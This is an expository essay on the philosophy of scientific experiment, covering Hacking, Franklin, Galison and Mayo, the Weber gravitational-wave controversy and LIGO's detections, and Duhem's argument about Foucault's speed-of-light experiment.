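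The grid argument assumes that the shrinking process preserves the pattern. Hacking replies that we can check this with a microscope. The check could easily have failed, even though it relies on the instrument being tested. If either the shrinking or the microscope scrambled the pattern, the letters would be unreadable unless the other happened to unscramble them, and that coincidence would have to recur in every kind of microscope. As with Chadwick's blocked alpha particles, someone knew in advance what a working instrument ought to show. The check is limited, however, because a microscope that gives a good picture of a metal grid might produce false globules in wet tissue.

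Hacking also thought that people learn to trust microscopes by using them to do things. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into a cell, turn a screw, and watch fluid come out of the needle where she expected. This makes her much more confident that the part of the cell she aimed at is really there.

### "A life of its own"

In another chapter, *Experiment* (1983), Hacking complained that philosophers of science constantly discuss theories but "say almost nothing about experiment", and claimed that experimentation "has a life of its own". In 1989 Robert Ackermann gave the name "new experimentalism" to the work of Hacking and others who shared this complaint, including Allan Franklin and the historian Peter Galison.

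The movement was less new than its name suggests. Simons and Vagelli report in *Were experiments ever neglected?* (2021) that the German philosopher Hugo Dingler claimed in 1928 that nobody had yet written a real philosophy of experiment. In France, Gaston Bachelard was writing by 1931 about phenomena that exist only because scientists create them in laboratories. But he described the paths of isotopes in a mass spectroscope as "reified theorems", or theory in physical form. That view is hard to reconcile with Hacking's belief that experiments are largely independent of theory.

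The movement was not unified either. *We have never been ‘new experimentalists’*, which Simons wrote with Jan Potters, argues that people who studied experiments in the 1980s agreed on little except that experiments deserved attention. They included sociologists such as Harry Collins and Andrew Pickering, who used close studies of laboratories to argue that evidence alone does not settle disputes. Hacking counted them as philosophers of experiment, and philosophers and sociologists did not divide the subject between them until the late 1990s. So people can study experiments closely without thinking that experiments are independent of theory.

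Hacking's slogan combines several claims, one of which is that people may experiment without a theory to test. The astronomer William Herschel, for example, had no theory that led him to look for heat beyond the visible spectrum. He observed the Sun through coloured glass to protect his eyes, and Catalyst, a science magazine for schools, quotes him as surprised that some pieces of glass let through more of the heat and others more of the light. He then used a prism to spread sunlight into its colours and found that a thermometer warmed up even beyond the red end, where he could see no light. In a paper of March 1800, he called this warmth felt at a distance "radiant heat", as American Scientist's *Herschel and the Puzzle of Infrared* recounts.

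Historians sometimes add the theory afterwards. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered faint radiation coming from the whole sky while working on antennas, and did not know that theorists expected such radiation from the Big Bang. Franklin quotes a later book in which radio astronomers build a sensitive receiver to find out whether the theorists were right. But an experimenter without a theory still has a question, and in *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023), a reflection on the movement, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the experimenter must still rule out the ways the answer could be wrong, just as in testing a hypothesis.

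A second claim is that experimental results can outlast the theories of their time. Physicists gave up both Herschel's theory of radiant heat and that of his harshest critic, John Leslie, but they kept Herschel's discovery of the infrared. Galison, in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, rejects both the view that theory rests on a fixed foundation of observation and the view that theory determines what people observe. He thinks theories, experiments and instruments each have their own history and need not all change at once. For example, physicists went on measuring the electron's gyromagnetic ratio while classical physics gave way to early quantum theory and then to quantum mechanics, so supporters of the old and new theories shared some evidence. Ackermann similarly argued that instruments keep giving the same readings after a theory changes. However, Franklin points out that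 an instrument may also keep giving the same wrong reading.

### Spraying electrons

The third claim is that using something as a tool gives us reason to believe in it. A friend told Hacking about an experiment to look for loose quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of the electron's. Physicists held a small ball of niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge, to see whether it passed from negative to positive at zero or at a third of a unit. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, his friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise it and electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

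The physicists were using electrons and positrons as equipment while the quarks were still in doubt. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), Hacking argues that the electron stops being hypothetical once people can use it systematically to investigate something else. This position, called entity realism, allows someone to believe in electrons without believing that any particular theory of them is true.

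Critics object that nobody can manipulate a thing without some description of it. The physicist can operate her source and find that the ball's charge has gone up, but she has to know something about positrons to say that they caused the change. Priestley could have used Hacking's argument to defend phlogiston. He could, as he saw it, add phlogiston to the air whenever he liked by burning a candle in a closed jar, and then measure the effect, yet phlogiston did not exist.

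An entity realist can reply that the description need not be a full theory. J. J. Thomson measured the ratio of charge to mass for what he called "corpuscles" in 1897, long before quantum mechanics, and people with very different theories of the electron have accepted such facts about it. This reply is fair for electrons, but it doesn't help us recognise when we are positing another entity that, like phlogiston, doesn't exist. Priestley was changing something real, the composition of the air, but was wrong about what it was. Reiner and Pierson (1995) argue that Hacking's case depends on inference to the best explanation, because it asks us to believe in electrons on the grounds that they would best explain why the spraying works. Hacking had hoped to avoid arguments of this kind.

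Mayo suggests separating the claim that an effect is real from the claim that an entity is real. An experiment can help judge between theories even if only the first claim is secure. Physicists who disagree about what positrons are, for example, can still agree that the charge on the ball went up.

### Franklin's strategies

Skaer had two kinds of microscope and could handle his specimens. An astronomer may have only one kind of telescope, and she cannot inject fluid into a star. Franklin therefore added seven strategies to Hacking's two, which were to intervene and to compare different instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates each of them:

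| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Check that the apparatus reproduces something known (calibration) | A new spectrometer should show the familiar lines of hydrogen |
| Look for artefacts that ought to be there | If a chemist has mixed her sample with oil, the oil's spectrum should appear too |
| Rule out other explanations | Researchers who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings excluded lightning, dust and faulty transmission |
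| Ask whether a fault could produce such results | A bad telescope might create spots near Jupiter, but hardly spots that obey Kepler's third law |
| Explain the result with a well-supported theory | Two experiments put the mass of the W particle at 81 and 80 GeV, and theory predicted 82 |
| Use apparatus based on a well-supported theory | Radio telescopes and electron microscopes |
| Use statistics | Particle physicists ask how often chance would produce a signal as large as theirs |

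Franklin doesn't think any of these guarantees a correct result, and physicists combine as many as they can. The discovery of the W particle shows why they need more than one. Physicists were looking for the particle because electroweak theory predicted it, so when they supported the result by its agreement with the prediction, they relied on the theory they were testing. Franklin replies that a background effect would be very unlikely to imitate a particle of the right mass. The result could have disagreed with the prediction, so the agreement was some evidence that the apparatus worked. But someone who doubted the theory would want other reasons to trust the detectors, which the experimenters had.

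### Deciding when to stop

Researchers can always look for another source of error. Galison's *How Experiments End* (1987) argues that they stop when they believe their result would withstand criticism. One of his cases is the discovery of weak neutral currents in the 1970s. When a neutrino, a particle that rarely interacts with matter, strikes an atomic nucleus, it often turns into another particle called a muon, but not in a neutral-current event. Stray neutrons can produce similar traces, so the experimenters had to show that neutrons could not account for all of their events.

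Some members of the group that used Gargamelle, a large detector at the European laboratory CERN, were persuaded mainly by one photograph of a neutrino striking an electron. Others relied on the positions of the events, which were distributed differently from those that neutrons would cause. David Cline, who worked on another experiment, had spent much of his career on searches that found no neutral currents. He eventually wrote, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away."

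Theory affected what these physicists were able to find. One experiment was originally designed to record an event only if it produced a muon, which would have excluded all neutral-current events. The experimenters changed the design after others convinced them that the search for neutral currents mattered to theory. The change allowed the experiment to detect these events but did not affect whether they occurred.

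Pickering explained the end of the search differently. He thought particle physicists accepted neutral currents because they could "ply their trade more profitably" in a world that contained them. Franklin cites Cline as a counterexample, since Cline accepted an effect that his own earlier results seemed to exclude. One physicist's change of mind cannot refute a claim about a whole profession, and Cline may have seen new opportunities too. But Pickering's explanation leaves out the months in which people who wanted the effect to disappear tried and failed to get rid of it.

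Galison later distinguished physicists who look for a single perfect picture from those who count large numbers of events. Kent Staley replied that both groups use the same statistical form of argument. A single photograph is convincing only if background processes would very rarely produce one like it.

### Mayo's severe tests

Mayo turned this idea into a general account of evidence. Mayo (2000) complains that philosophers' formulas for evidence call for information that scientists seldom have, such as a complete list of possible hypotheses. The formulas also leave no place for something scientists regularly consider, how often a method leads to mistakes. On her account, a hypothesis *H* passes a severe test *T* with data *x* if

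1. *x* fits *H*, and
2. if *H* were false, *T* would very probably have given a result that fits *H* less well than *x* does.

The probability in the second condition describes how good the test is at exposing an error, not how probable *H* is.

Particle physicists in the 1960s looked for new particles by plotting the number of events at each mass and searching for a bump above a smooth background. In any one interval of mass, chance produces a deviation of at least three standard deviations with probability 0.0027. Suppose a physicist decides in advance to look at a single interval, and finds a bump of that size. If there were no particle, the probability of a smaller deviation would be

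1 − 0.0027 = 0.9973.

Her claim to have found a particle has passed a severe test.

Now suppose that her colleague searches 1,000 intervals and reports the largest bump, which is also three standard deviations high. If there were no particles, and the intervals varied independently, the probability that every deviation would be smaller is

0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07.

The colleague would have found a bump at least this large about 93 per cent of the time even if there was nothing to find, so his claim has not passed a severe test, although his bump is as big as hers. Physicists noticed that they were plotting enough graphs for this to happen and raised their standard to four standard deviations. If there is nothing to find, the chance of so large a deviation in one interval is 0.000064, and the colleague's probability of finding none would rise to about 0.94.

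Neither physicist needs a theory of the new particle to do this calculation, but both must know what the background looks like. If the background has a bump of its own, the figures are wrong. This matches Mayo's general view that an experiment's assumptions need not include the theory under test or anything equally doubtful.

Large theories are harder to test severely. The best plates from the 1919 eclipse severely tested the claim that starlight bends by more than half the deflection Einstein predicted, but not general relativity as a whole, since another theory might have predicted nearly the same bending. Confirming more of relativity's predictions helps only where rival theories predict something else.

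Mayo lists the tension between local tests and large-scale theories as an open issue. She can say which parts of a theory have passed severe tests and leave the rest undecided. But scientists also rely on their theories in situations where nobody has tested them, and severe tests of small claims cannot by themselves justify that reliance.

### Adjusting the apparatus

All these arguments assume that researchers can trust an instrument without first accepting the theory they want to test. Hacking thought this was easy in biology. People need theory to build a microscope but very little to use one, and the physics they do use has nothing to do with cells. This independence holds for physics and cells but might not hold for another instrument and theory. Franklin accepts that scientists cannot always separate the theory of the apparatus from the theory of what they are studying.

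By 1992 Hacking was describing mature laboratory sciences as "self-vindicating", meaning that their theories and equipment develop together until they fit. Agreement between the two is then less impressive, because if researchers adjust an instrument until its results make sense and adjust their theory to suit the results, the two may agree even if the theory is false.

Pickering's example was another search for quarks. Giacomo Morpurgo used a modern version of Millikan's apparatus and at first found charges of every size. After he moved two metal plates farther apart, he found only whole units of charge. He worked out a theoretical explanation, decided that the apparatus was now working, and reported that he had found no quarks. Pickering concluded that an experiment succeeds when the apparatus, the theory of the apparatus and the theory of the phenomenon support one another, and that researchers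 can adjust all three.

Franklin replies that Morpurgo had a better reason to move the plates. Physicists had known since Millikan that fractional charges, if they exist at all, are very rare, so an apparatus that failed to show whole units was not measuring charge accurately. Physicists who believed in free quarks could accept this as readily as those who didn't. Moving the plates also would not have hidden a quark, as long as the apparatus could still register a third of a unit afterward. If Morpurgo had found a few fractional charges among the whole ones and kept adjusting until they went away, Pickering's description would have been a serious criticism.

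Morpurgo could recognise a faulty apparatus because Millikan had already shown what ordinary charges look like. Physicists trying to detect something for the first time may have no such result. Collins, who disputed Franklin's account of calibration, took his main example from a search of this kind.

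## Gravitational waves: when the detector and the discovery are in doubt together

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Gravity is so weak that only violent events among stars could produce waves measurable on Earth. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built detectors for these waves. Nobody had detected a gravitational wave before, so he could not check his detectors on a known one.

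Weber hung an aluminium bar of about a ton and a half in a vacuum chamber and insulated it from vibrations with layers of lead and rubber. A passing gravitational wave should make the bar ring, and crystals attached to the bar would convert the ringing into an electrical signal. But heat also makes a bar vibrate, so its record is full of peaks that have nothing to do with gravitational waves. Weber therefore compared two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne, near Chicago, and counted the peaks that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many of these coincidences were due to chance, he shifted one record by a few seconds and counted again. If he found more coincidences without the shift, something had probably disturbed both bars.

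In 1969 Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, at a rate of about seven peaks a day. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2017), this was about a thousand times more than calculations from general relativity allowed. Other physicists still thought the claim worth checking. One of them, James Levine, later recalled that he was persuaded mainly by Weber's report that the peaks followed sidereal rather than solar time, as they should if the source lay outside the solar system. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim, though he defended it until he died in 2000.

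### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing these physicists in 1972, while they were still arguing. He concluded that they were caught in a circle, which he called the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. If a second group builds a detector and sees nothing, there may be no detectable waves, or the detector may be bad.

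Most experiments avoid the circle because people already know what success looks like. In a 2016 chapter, Franklin and Collins recall Collins's example of a physicist who had great trouble building a certain type of laser. He could always tell whether it was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

Collins asked the physicists how they decided which groups to believe. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's book, lists some of their answers: the experimenter's personality, nationality and record of past failures, the prestige of his university, and whether he worked in industry. Weber found fault with all six negative experiments, and his critics found fault with five of them. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could establish which results were valid. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow. People may rely on reputation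 because it is quicker, even when better reasons are available.

Collins had to explain why the dispute ended if argument could not settle it. He thought most of the negative results were inconclusive, since each might have reflected the experimenter's lack of skill. Then Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who worked with Levine, said in print that Weber was wrong, and others began to say so too. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace". Collins took this as evidence that Garwin knew he needed more than data to end the argument.

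### Four problems with Weber's evidence

Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good scientific reasons to reject Weber's claim. Garwin gave several of them in a December 1974 letter, which Physics Today printed with Weber's answer under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

David Douglass, who had his own detector at the University of Rochester, found a mistake in Weber's computer program. The program divided each record into 1,000 intervals of a tenth of a second. If one bar produced a peak in the first or last interval, the program wrongly matched it with the next peak from the other bar, whenever that came. This error produced nearly all the supposed coincidences on a tape Douglass had of four days of Weber's latest data.

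The second problem was a mismatch in time zones. Weber had compared data from one of his bars with data from Douglass's and reported an excess of coincidences 2.6 standard deviations above chance. But he had assumed that both laboratories recorded the same time, when one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. The peaks he had matched were four hours apart, so no single gravitational wave could have caused both.

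Garwin also thought the coincidences were too exact. Weber's excess fell within a single tenth of a second, but his electronics included a filter that would smear out any real disturbance. When Levine simulated the apparatus, genuine pulses produced coincidences spread over several tenths of a second. Garwin concluded that gravitational waves could not have produced Weber's data.

Finally, Garwin suspected that Weber had chosen his thresholds, the heights a peak had to reach to count, after seeing how they affected the results. Levine showed how misleading this could be by generating two streams of random numbers and dividing them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds on each stream, which made nine combinations, and kept the one that gave the most coincidences. Chance alone should have produced 1,811 coincidences, with a standard deviation of 42. Levine's random numbers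 gave 258 more than that, an excess of six standard deviations.

Weber had answers to some of this. He said his conclusions had never depended on one series of tapes, and that the disputed tape still showed about eight events a day after he corrected the program. Two of the laboratories that had checked the tape had made bigger mistakes than his. He had not published the comparison with Rochester as a positive result, and he said it still showed an excess after all the corrections. In 1976 he published data showing an excess at several thresholds, though the excess ranged from about two standard deviations to more than four.

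These answers leave Weber in a weak position, though they are not absurd. A program that matches peaks at different times is faulty whether or not gravitational waves exist, and so is a comparison between clocks four hours apart. If Weber's procedure could find an excess in records that did not overlap in time, then finding an excess in overlapping records was poor evidence of waves. His critics could show all this without saying how many waves there should be or appealing to general relativity. Such an appeal would have been suspect, because the experiment might have shown the theory to be wrong.

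### Pulses with a known size

Franklin's other main argument concerns calibration. Several of Weber's critics sent small pulses of known energy into their bars to stand in for gravitational waves, and their detectors registered the pulses. Weber's detector did not when his group tried the same test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critics could not detect the pulses either if they used Weber's method of analysis.

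Weber's nonlinear algorithm looked for changes in the energy of the bar's vibration. His critics preferred a linear algorithm, which also used the timing of the vibration. Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, which most physicists expected gravitational waves to produce. But his own algorithm found more coincidences in his data, so he concluded that the real waves must come in longer pulses. He pointed out that a single strong disturbance could push his algorithm's output over the threshold several times. Levine replied that noise would do the same, so the algorithm gave real signals no advantage.

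Theory could have biased these experiments, because the critics had chosen their algorithm to suit the waves they expected. If they had used only that algorithm, Weber could fairly have complained that they had looked for the wrong thing. But they also searched for long pulses and ran Weber's algorithm on their own data, and still found nothing. A group in Munich built two detectors as much like Weber's as possible, analysed the output with both algorithms, and in 1978 reported no sign of anything affecting both detectors at once.

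Weber had also suggested that his bars might be more sensitive than anyone had calculated, because a wave could release energy already stored in the metal. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this in 1973. For two months they sent pulses into their detector that were too small to register unless stored energy amplified them, and they detected none. They then sent in trains of five larger pulses. If the first pulse had released stored energy, less would have remained for the later ones, which should have looked smaller, but all five came out about the same size.

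### What the pulse has to resemble

Collins answered that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. That similarity is usually too obvious to mention. Doctors don't worry that a thermometer tested in warm water might respond differently to a warm patient. But nobody had seen a gravitational wave affect a bar. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it at once. At least one physicist was worried enough to try calibrating his detector with the gravity of a small spinning bar.

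Collins thinks that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrical pulses as a fair test. He could have rejected the spinning bar too, since the pull of a nearby object is not a gravitational wave. On this view, calibration helped end the dispute because both sides agreed to let it. Physicists who made different judgements about which detectors were good would also have held different beliefs about the waves. For instance, if they had trusted both Weber's detector and one tuned to another frequency, they could have concluded that the waves came only at Weber's frequency.

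Collins is right that this was logically open to Weber, but it would have helped him less as more groups failed to detect the waves. It might explain why his detector missed the test pulses, but not why the Munich detectors, which were built and analysed like his, missed the waves. To explain that, he needed some further difference between the detectors, and he would have needed another for each group that failed. A new theory of gravitational waves also would not have fixed the errors in his program or his clocks.

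Boyd argues in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for. Physicists have to trust the procedure that produces the substitute signal, and that procedure depends on earlier ones. They stop the regress by provisionally adopting some assumptions, which later results may force them to revise, much as thermometer makers began with imperfect fixed points. Someone who doubts that a particular pulse resembles a gravitational wave can therefore be asked for a reason and can be shown to be wrong, though this doesn't prove that the pulse does resemble one.

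### What Collins and Franklin agree on

Collins and Franklin disagree less than they once seemed to. Collins denies ever calling Weber's critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin accepts that the physicists followed no formal rule, such as one that discredits a result after four mistakes but not three. Both think that the evidence did not logically force anyone to reject Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, and by 2016 both accepted that the way scientists come to accept a result has a social side.

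Franklin and Collins still disagree about what ended the dispute. Franklin thinks it was the accumulating negative results and faults in Weber's analysis, while Collins thinks Garwin's intervention was crucial. In their joint chapter, they note that the published panel discussion of gravitational waves from a conference in Tel Aviv in June 1974 ran to 56 pages, of which a summary of Garwin's experiment took up about a quarter of a page. This suggests that Garwin did not dominate the argument, at least in public, although his letter to Physics Today was still to come.

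Collins and Franklin differ partly because of their sources. Collins relied on interviews and Franklin mostly on published papers, where physicists are more likely to give technical reasons and less likely to mention someone's personality. Kinzel, in *Pluralism in Historiography*, uses their quarrel to argue that history is theory-laden too, because a historian's view of science affects which records she consults and how she reads them. Kinzel concludes that the available evidence sometimes fits more than one account, not that all accounts are equally good.

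Almassi (2009), in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, suggests that some of the social reasons were also evidence. A physicist who cannot inspect another group's apparatus has to decide how far to trust the people who built it. Their record of mistakes is relevant to that decision, unlike their nationality. The errors with the program and the clocks seem best understood this way. Neither proved that Weber's remaining coincidences were spurious, but together they gave his colleagues good reason to doubt results they could not check.

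### A signal in two places

Collins went on studying the search for gravitational waves for more than forty years. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) counts about half a dozen later claims from detectors more sensitive than Weber's. Physicists rejected all of them after fierce arguments. By then most of the effort had moved to a different kind of instrument. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, has one detector in Louisiana and another 3,000 kilometres away in Washington State. Each is a much larger version of Michelson and Morley's apparatus, with a laser and arms four kilometres long, and can register a change in arm length of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter.

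The LIGO team prepared for a detection by testing itself with fake signals, called blind injections. A few members were allowed to secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave, and the others knew that any signal might be fake. Two of these injections, made in 2007 and 2010, became known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog. The team spent about six months analysing Big Dog and had drafted a paper announcing it before they learned, in March 2011, that it was planted.

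In blind injections, as in Chadwick's trials in Vienna, someone who knew the right answer tested observers who did not. The injections could show whether the team would find a signal and whether it would claim too much. But Collins, who watched both analyses, points out that to interpret even a planted signal, the scientists had to agree on procedures and assumptions that no calculation could justify. His old objection to calibration also applies. The injected waves had the form that general relativity predicts, so finding them did not show that the team would have noticed a signal of a different form.

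On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second, rising in pitch and then dying away. It reached Louisiana about seven milliseconds before Washington, and the two records had the same shape. The team checked that nobody had injected the signal. In February 2016 they announced that it came from two black holes, about 36 and 29 times the mass of the sun, that had spiralled together and merged.

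To estimate how often noise might imitate such a signal, the team used Weber's old method of shifting one record against the other. Light takes only ten milliseconds to travel between the sites, and so do gravitational waves, so any coincidence that appears after a shift of a tenth of a second or more must be an accident. From 16 days of data, about 14 million different shifts gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of accidental coincidences. None was as strong as the signal. The team divided this figure by three, because it had sorted its candidates into three classes, and concluded that noise would produce such an event less than once in 203,000 years. The probability of one turning up by accident in those 16 days was therefore less than

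16 days/203,000 years ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

This calculation used a search that compared the data with waveforms derived from general relativity. But a different search had found the signal first, within minutes, by looking for bursts of power with a similar shape at both sites, without using any model of colliding black holes. Its false alarm rate was higher, though still less than one in 22,500 years. Someone who rejected general relativity would therefore have had the same reason as its supporters to believe that something had disturbed both detectors, without having to accept that it was a pair of black holes.

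### The challenge from Copenhagen

Shifting the records only estimates accidents that occur independently at the two sites. If something like a magnetic disturbance affected both detectors together, its effects would no longer coincide in the shifted records, and the estimate would miss them. The team monitored magnetic fields, ground vibrations and other possible causes, and found nothing strong enough to account for the signal.

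In 2017 James Creswell, Andrew Jackson and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, who were not members of the LIGO team, subtracted the gravitational wave from LIGO's published data and examined what was left. The remaining noise at the two sites should have been unrelated, but they reported that it matched with a delay of about seven milliseconds, the same as the signal's. If they were right, either the LIGO team had failed to separate signal from noise or something other than a gravitational wave was affecting both detectors.

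Ian Harry, a member of the LIGO team, replied that some of the correlations came from the way the Copenhagen group had processed the data. The group had also subtracted a waveform that LIGO had published to illustrate the discovery, rather than the one that best fitted the data. Subtracting a slightly wrong waveform leaves a little of the signal in both records, and these remnants correlate at the same delay as the signal.

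In 2019 Alex Nielsen and colleagues repeated the test with the best-fitting waveform. They used the Copenhagen group's own measure of correlation and compared the result with stretches of data in which nobody had claimed a signal. They found no significant correlation between the leftover noise at the two sites. This is a good answer because they accepted the critics' test and changed only the disputed step. The critics could make their case because LIGO had released its data, just as Dyson had printed the measurements from his rejected plates.

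By then physicists also had evidence that did not depend on LIGO's treatment of noise. In August 2017 the detectors recorded waves from two merging neutron stars, and a satellite registered a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky less than two seconds after the merger. Telescopes then found a fading glow in a galaxy there. Whatever correlated the noise in two interferometers could not have produced that glow.

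Collins learned of the 2015 signal from the team's emails on the day it arrived, assumed it was another false alarm, and by Thursday had decided it was "the ‘real thing’". As a sociologist, he still refuses to explain the physicists' agreement by saying that the waves are real, because he thinks this would stop people asking how the agreement came about. But he says physicists can now judge a detector by whether it finds gravitational waves. New detectors have a known signal to reproduce, so the regress has ended for this instrument for the same reason it never began for the laser.

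### Testing relativity with its own waveforms

The team still needed general relativity to work out what had produced the waves. Nobody can solve Einstein's equations exactly for two merging black holes, so physicists use approximations and computer simulations to calculate the waveform for each combination of masses and spins. They look for the combination whose waveform best fits the data. In 2023 the philosopher Jamee Elder pointed out that this is circular. To learn about the black holes, physicists must assume that their models describe such mergers correctly, but their only evidence about how black holes merge comes from these same observations. This circularity matters most when they use the observations to test general relativity. Elder and Juliusz Doboszewski have since widened the question in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (2025).

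If general relativity is slightly wrong about mergers, the best-fitting waveform might still match the data well but give the wrong masses. Physicists would then mistake a failure of the theory for an unusual pair of black holes. The LIGO team has two tests that could expose some such errors.

The residuals test subtracts the best-fitting waveform and asks whether anything remains besides noise. For the 2015 signal, the strength of whatever remained in both detectors was at most 7.3 times the typical noise, with 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 24 for the signal itself. The fraction of the true signal that relativity's waveform captured was therefore at least

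√[24²/(24² + 7.3²)] ≈ 0.96.

The waveform could have missed at most about 4 per cent of the signal. The fit could have been much worse, so using relativity to model the signal did not guarantee that relativity would pass the test. But the test detects only departures from relativity that no choice of masses and spins can imitate.

The consistency test is better suited to that problem. The team split the signal at 132 hertz, roughly where the black holes stopped circling and began to merge. They estimated the masses and spins of the two black holes from the early part, then used relativity to calculate the mass and spin of the single black hole that should result. They also estimated the final black hole's mass and spin from the late part alone. If relativity fails when gravity is strongest, wrong masses that fit one part will probably not fit the other.

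Like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, this test would miss an error that affected both parts equally. In 2015 the two estimates agreed, but both were imprecise, so a moderate departure from relativity could have gone undetected.

A much clearer signal arrived on 14 January 2025. GW250114, named after its date, came from black holes of about 34 and 32 solar masses, much like the first pair, but because the detectors had improved, it stood out from the noise by a factor of about 80, compared with 24 for the first signal. Physicists could now detect more of what happened after the merger. A newly formed black hole vibrates like a struck bell, with several tones that quickly fade. According to relativity, the black hole's mass and spin determine the frequencies of all these tones, so physicists can use one tone to predict another. In GW250114 they found a second tone, and its frequency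 agreed with the prediction to within about 30 per cent.

The team also tested Stephen Hawking's 1971 theorem that the total surface area of black holes cannot shrink. They estimated the areas of the two original black holes from the early part of the signal and the area of the final one from the late part. They left out up to five of the strongest cycles in between, where the models are hardest to trust. The final area was larger than the two original areas combined, as the theorem requires.

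Both results make it harder to believe that the fitting procedure has hidden a serious error in relativity's account of mergers. But the analysis still relies on relativity, which physicists use to turn frequencies into masses and areas. An agreement within 30 per cent also leaves room for rival theories of gravity. For most of these theories, nobody has yet calculated the complete waveform of a merger, so physicists cannot say whether another theory would fit GW250114 as well as relativity does.

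## The speed of light in water: why one experiment cannot refute one hypothesis

Scientists who agree about a result can still disagree about which of their assumptions it refutes. In 1850 the French physicist Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in water with its speed in air. Physicists had long argued over whether light consists of particles, as Newton thought, or of waves. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, as the wave theory predicted. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had spent years defending the particle theory, then gave it up.

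In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book, Duhem thought Biot was right to stop defending the hypothesis that light consists of particles. But he denied that Foucault had refuted it, or that refuting it would have proved the wave theory.

### The greenish spot

Light bends when it enters water at an angle. Newton's followers explained this by supposing that water attracts the particles of light when they come very close to its surface. The pull is straight down into the water, so it speeds up a particle's downward motion and leaves its sideways motion unchanged. Let *i* be the angle between the ray and the vertical in air, and *r* the smaller angle in water. If the sideways speed is the same on both sides of the surface, then

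speed in water / speed in air = sin *i* / sin *r*.

The ratio on the right is the refractive index, which is about 4/3 for water. On the particle theory, light should therefore travel a third faster in water than in air. On the wave theory, light bends because the waves slow down as they enter the water. The ratio of the speeds is then inverted, so light should travel in water at three-quarters of its speed in air.

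François Arago had proposed comparing the speeds of light in air and water, but his method was impractical, so Foucault modified it. He bounced light off a rapidly spinning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. The spinning mirror turned slightly before the light returned, so the light landed a little to one side, and further over the longer the trip had taken. A beam that travelled through air made a colourless spot, and one that passed through water made a greenish spot. If light were faster in water, the greenish spot would have been to the left of the colourless one, but Foucault saw it to the right.

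Supporters of either theory could see where the spot was. *Crucial Experiments Vindicated*, a reply to Duhem, argues that they could also describe the result in neutral terms. Duhem's objections concern what physicists may infer from the result.

### Which assumption is false?

Call the hypothesis that light consists of particles *H*. Nobody can derive a prediction about water from *H* alone. The particle theorists also needed auxiliary assumptions, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, to derive the prediction *O*, that light travels faster in water. The reasoning runs:

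1. If *H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ are all true, then *O* is true.
2. *O* is false.
3. So at least one of *H*, *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ is false.

The result does not logically require giving up *H*. A particle theorist could have kept *H* and given up the assumption that water pulls the particles only at right angles to its surface. She could instead have doubted that the position of the spot reliably measured delay, or given up the assumption that nothing delays the particles once they are inside the water.

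Suppose she chose the last of these. The particles move through water at 4/3 of their speed in air, as Newton's theory requires, but keep getting stuck. To bring their average speed down to three-quarters of the speed in air, they would have to spend

1 − (3/4)² = 7/16

of their time standing still, or about 44 per cent. Blue light bends more than red, so blue particles would have to move faster than red ones and also spend more of their time stuck. This is an ugly theory, but Foucault's result doesn't contradict it. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a system of optics on particles that agreed with Foucault, if they had thought it worth the trouble.

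Duhem had a better example of a rescued hypothesis, from an experiment by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener calculated that if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands on a photographic plate. No bands appeared, so he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had assumed that the light's intensity depends on the vibration's average kinetic energy. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could survive if intensity depended on potential energy instead.

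Poincaré's suggestion was reasonable. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of an electric and a magnetic vibration at right angles to each other, and a photographic plate responds to the electric one. The direction Neumann proposed was correct for the magnetic vibration.

Duhem compared a physicist facing a failed prediction to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor can't dissect her patient and has to work out which organ is diseased from symptoms that affect the whole body.

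### A third possibility

Francis Bacon hoped that a crucial experiment could establish one theory by refuting another. If there are only two possible explanations and an experiment eliminates one, the other must be true. Euclid proved theorems this way, by showing that their denial led to an absurdity. Arago similarly reasoned that if light was slower in water than in air, it was a wave.

Duhem's second argument is that refuting one claim can prove another in geometry because a theorem and its denial are the only possibilities. Even if Foucault had refuted "light is a particle," "light is a wave in the ether" would follow only if no third hypothesis were possible. Maxwell proposed a third, treating light as an electrical disturbance rather than the mechanical vibration that Arago had in mind.

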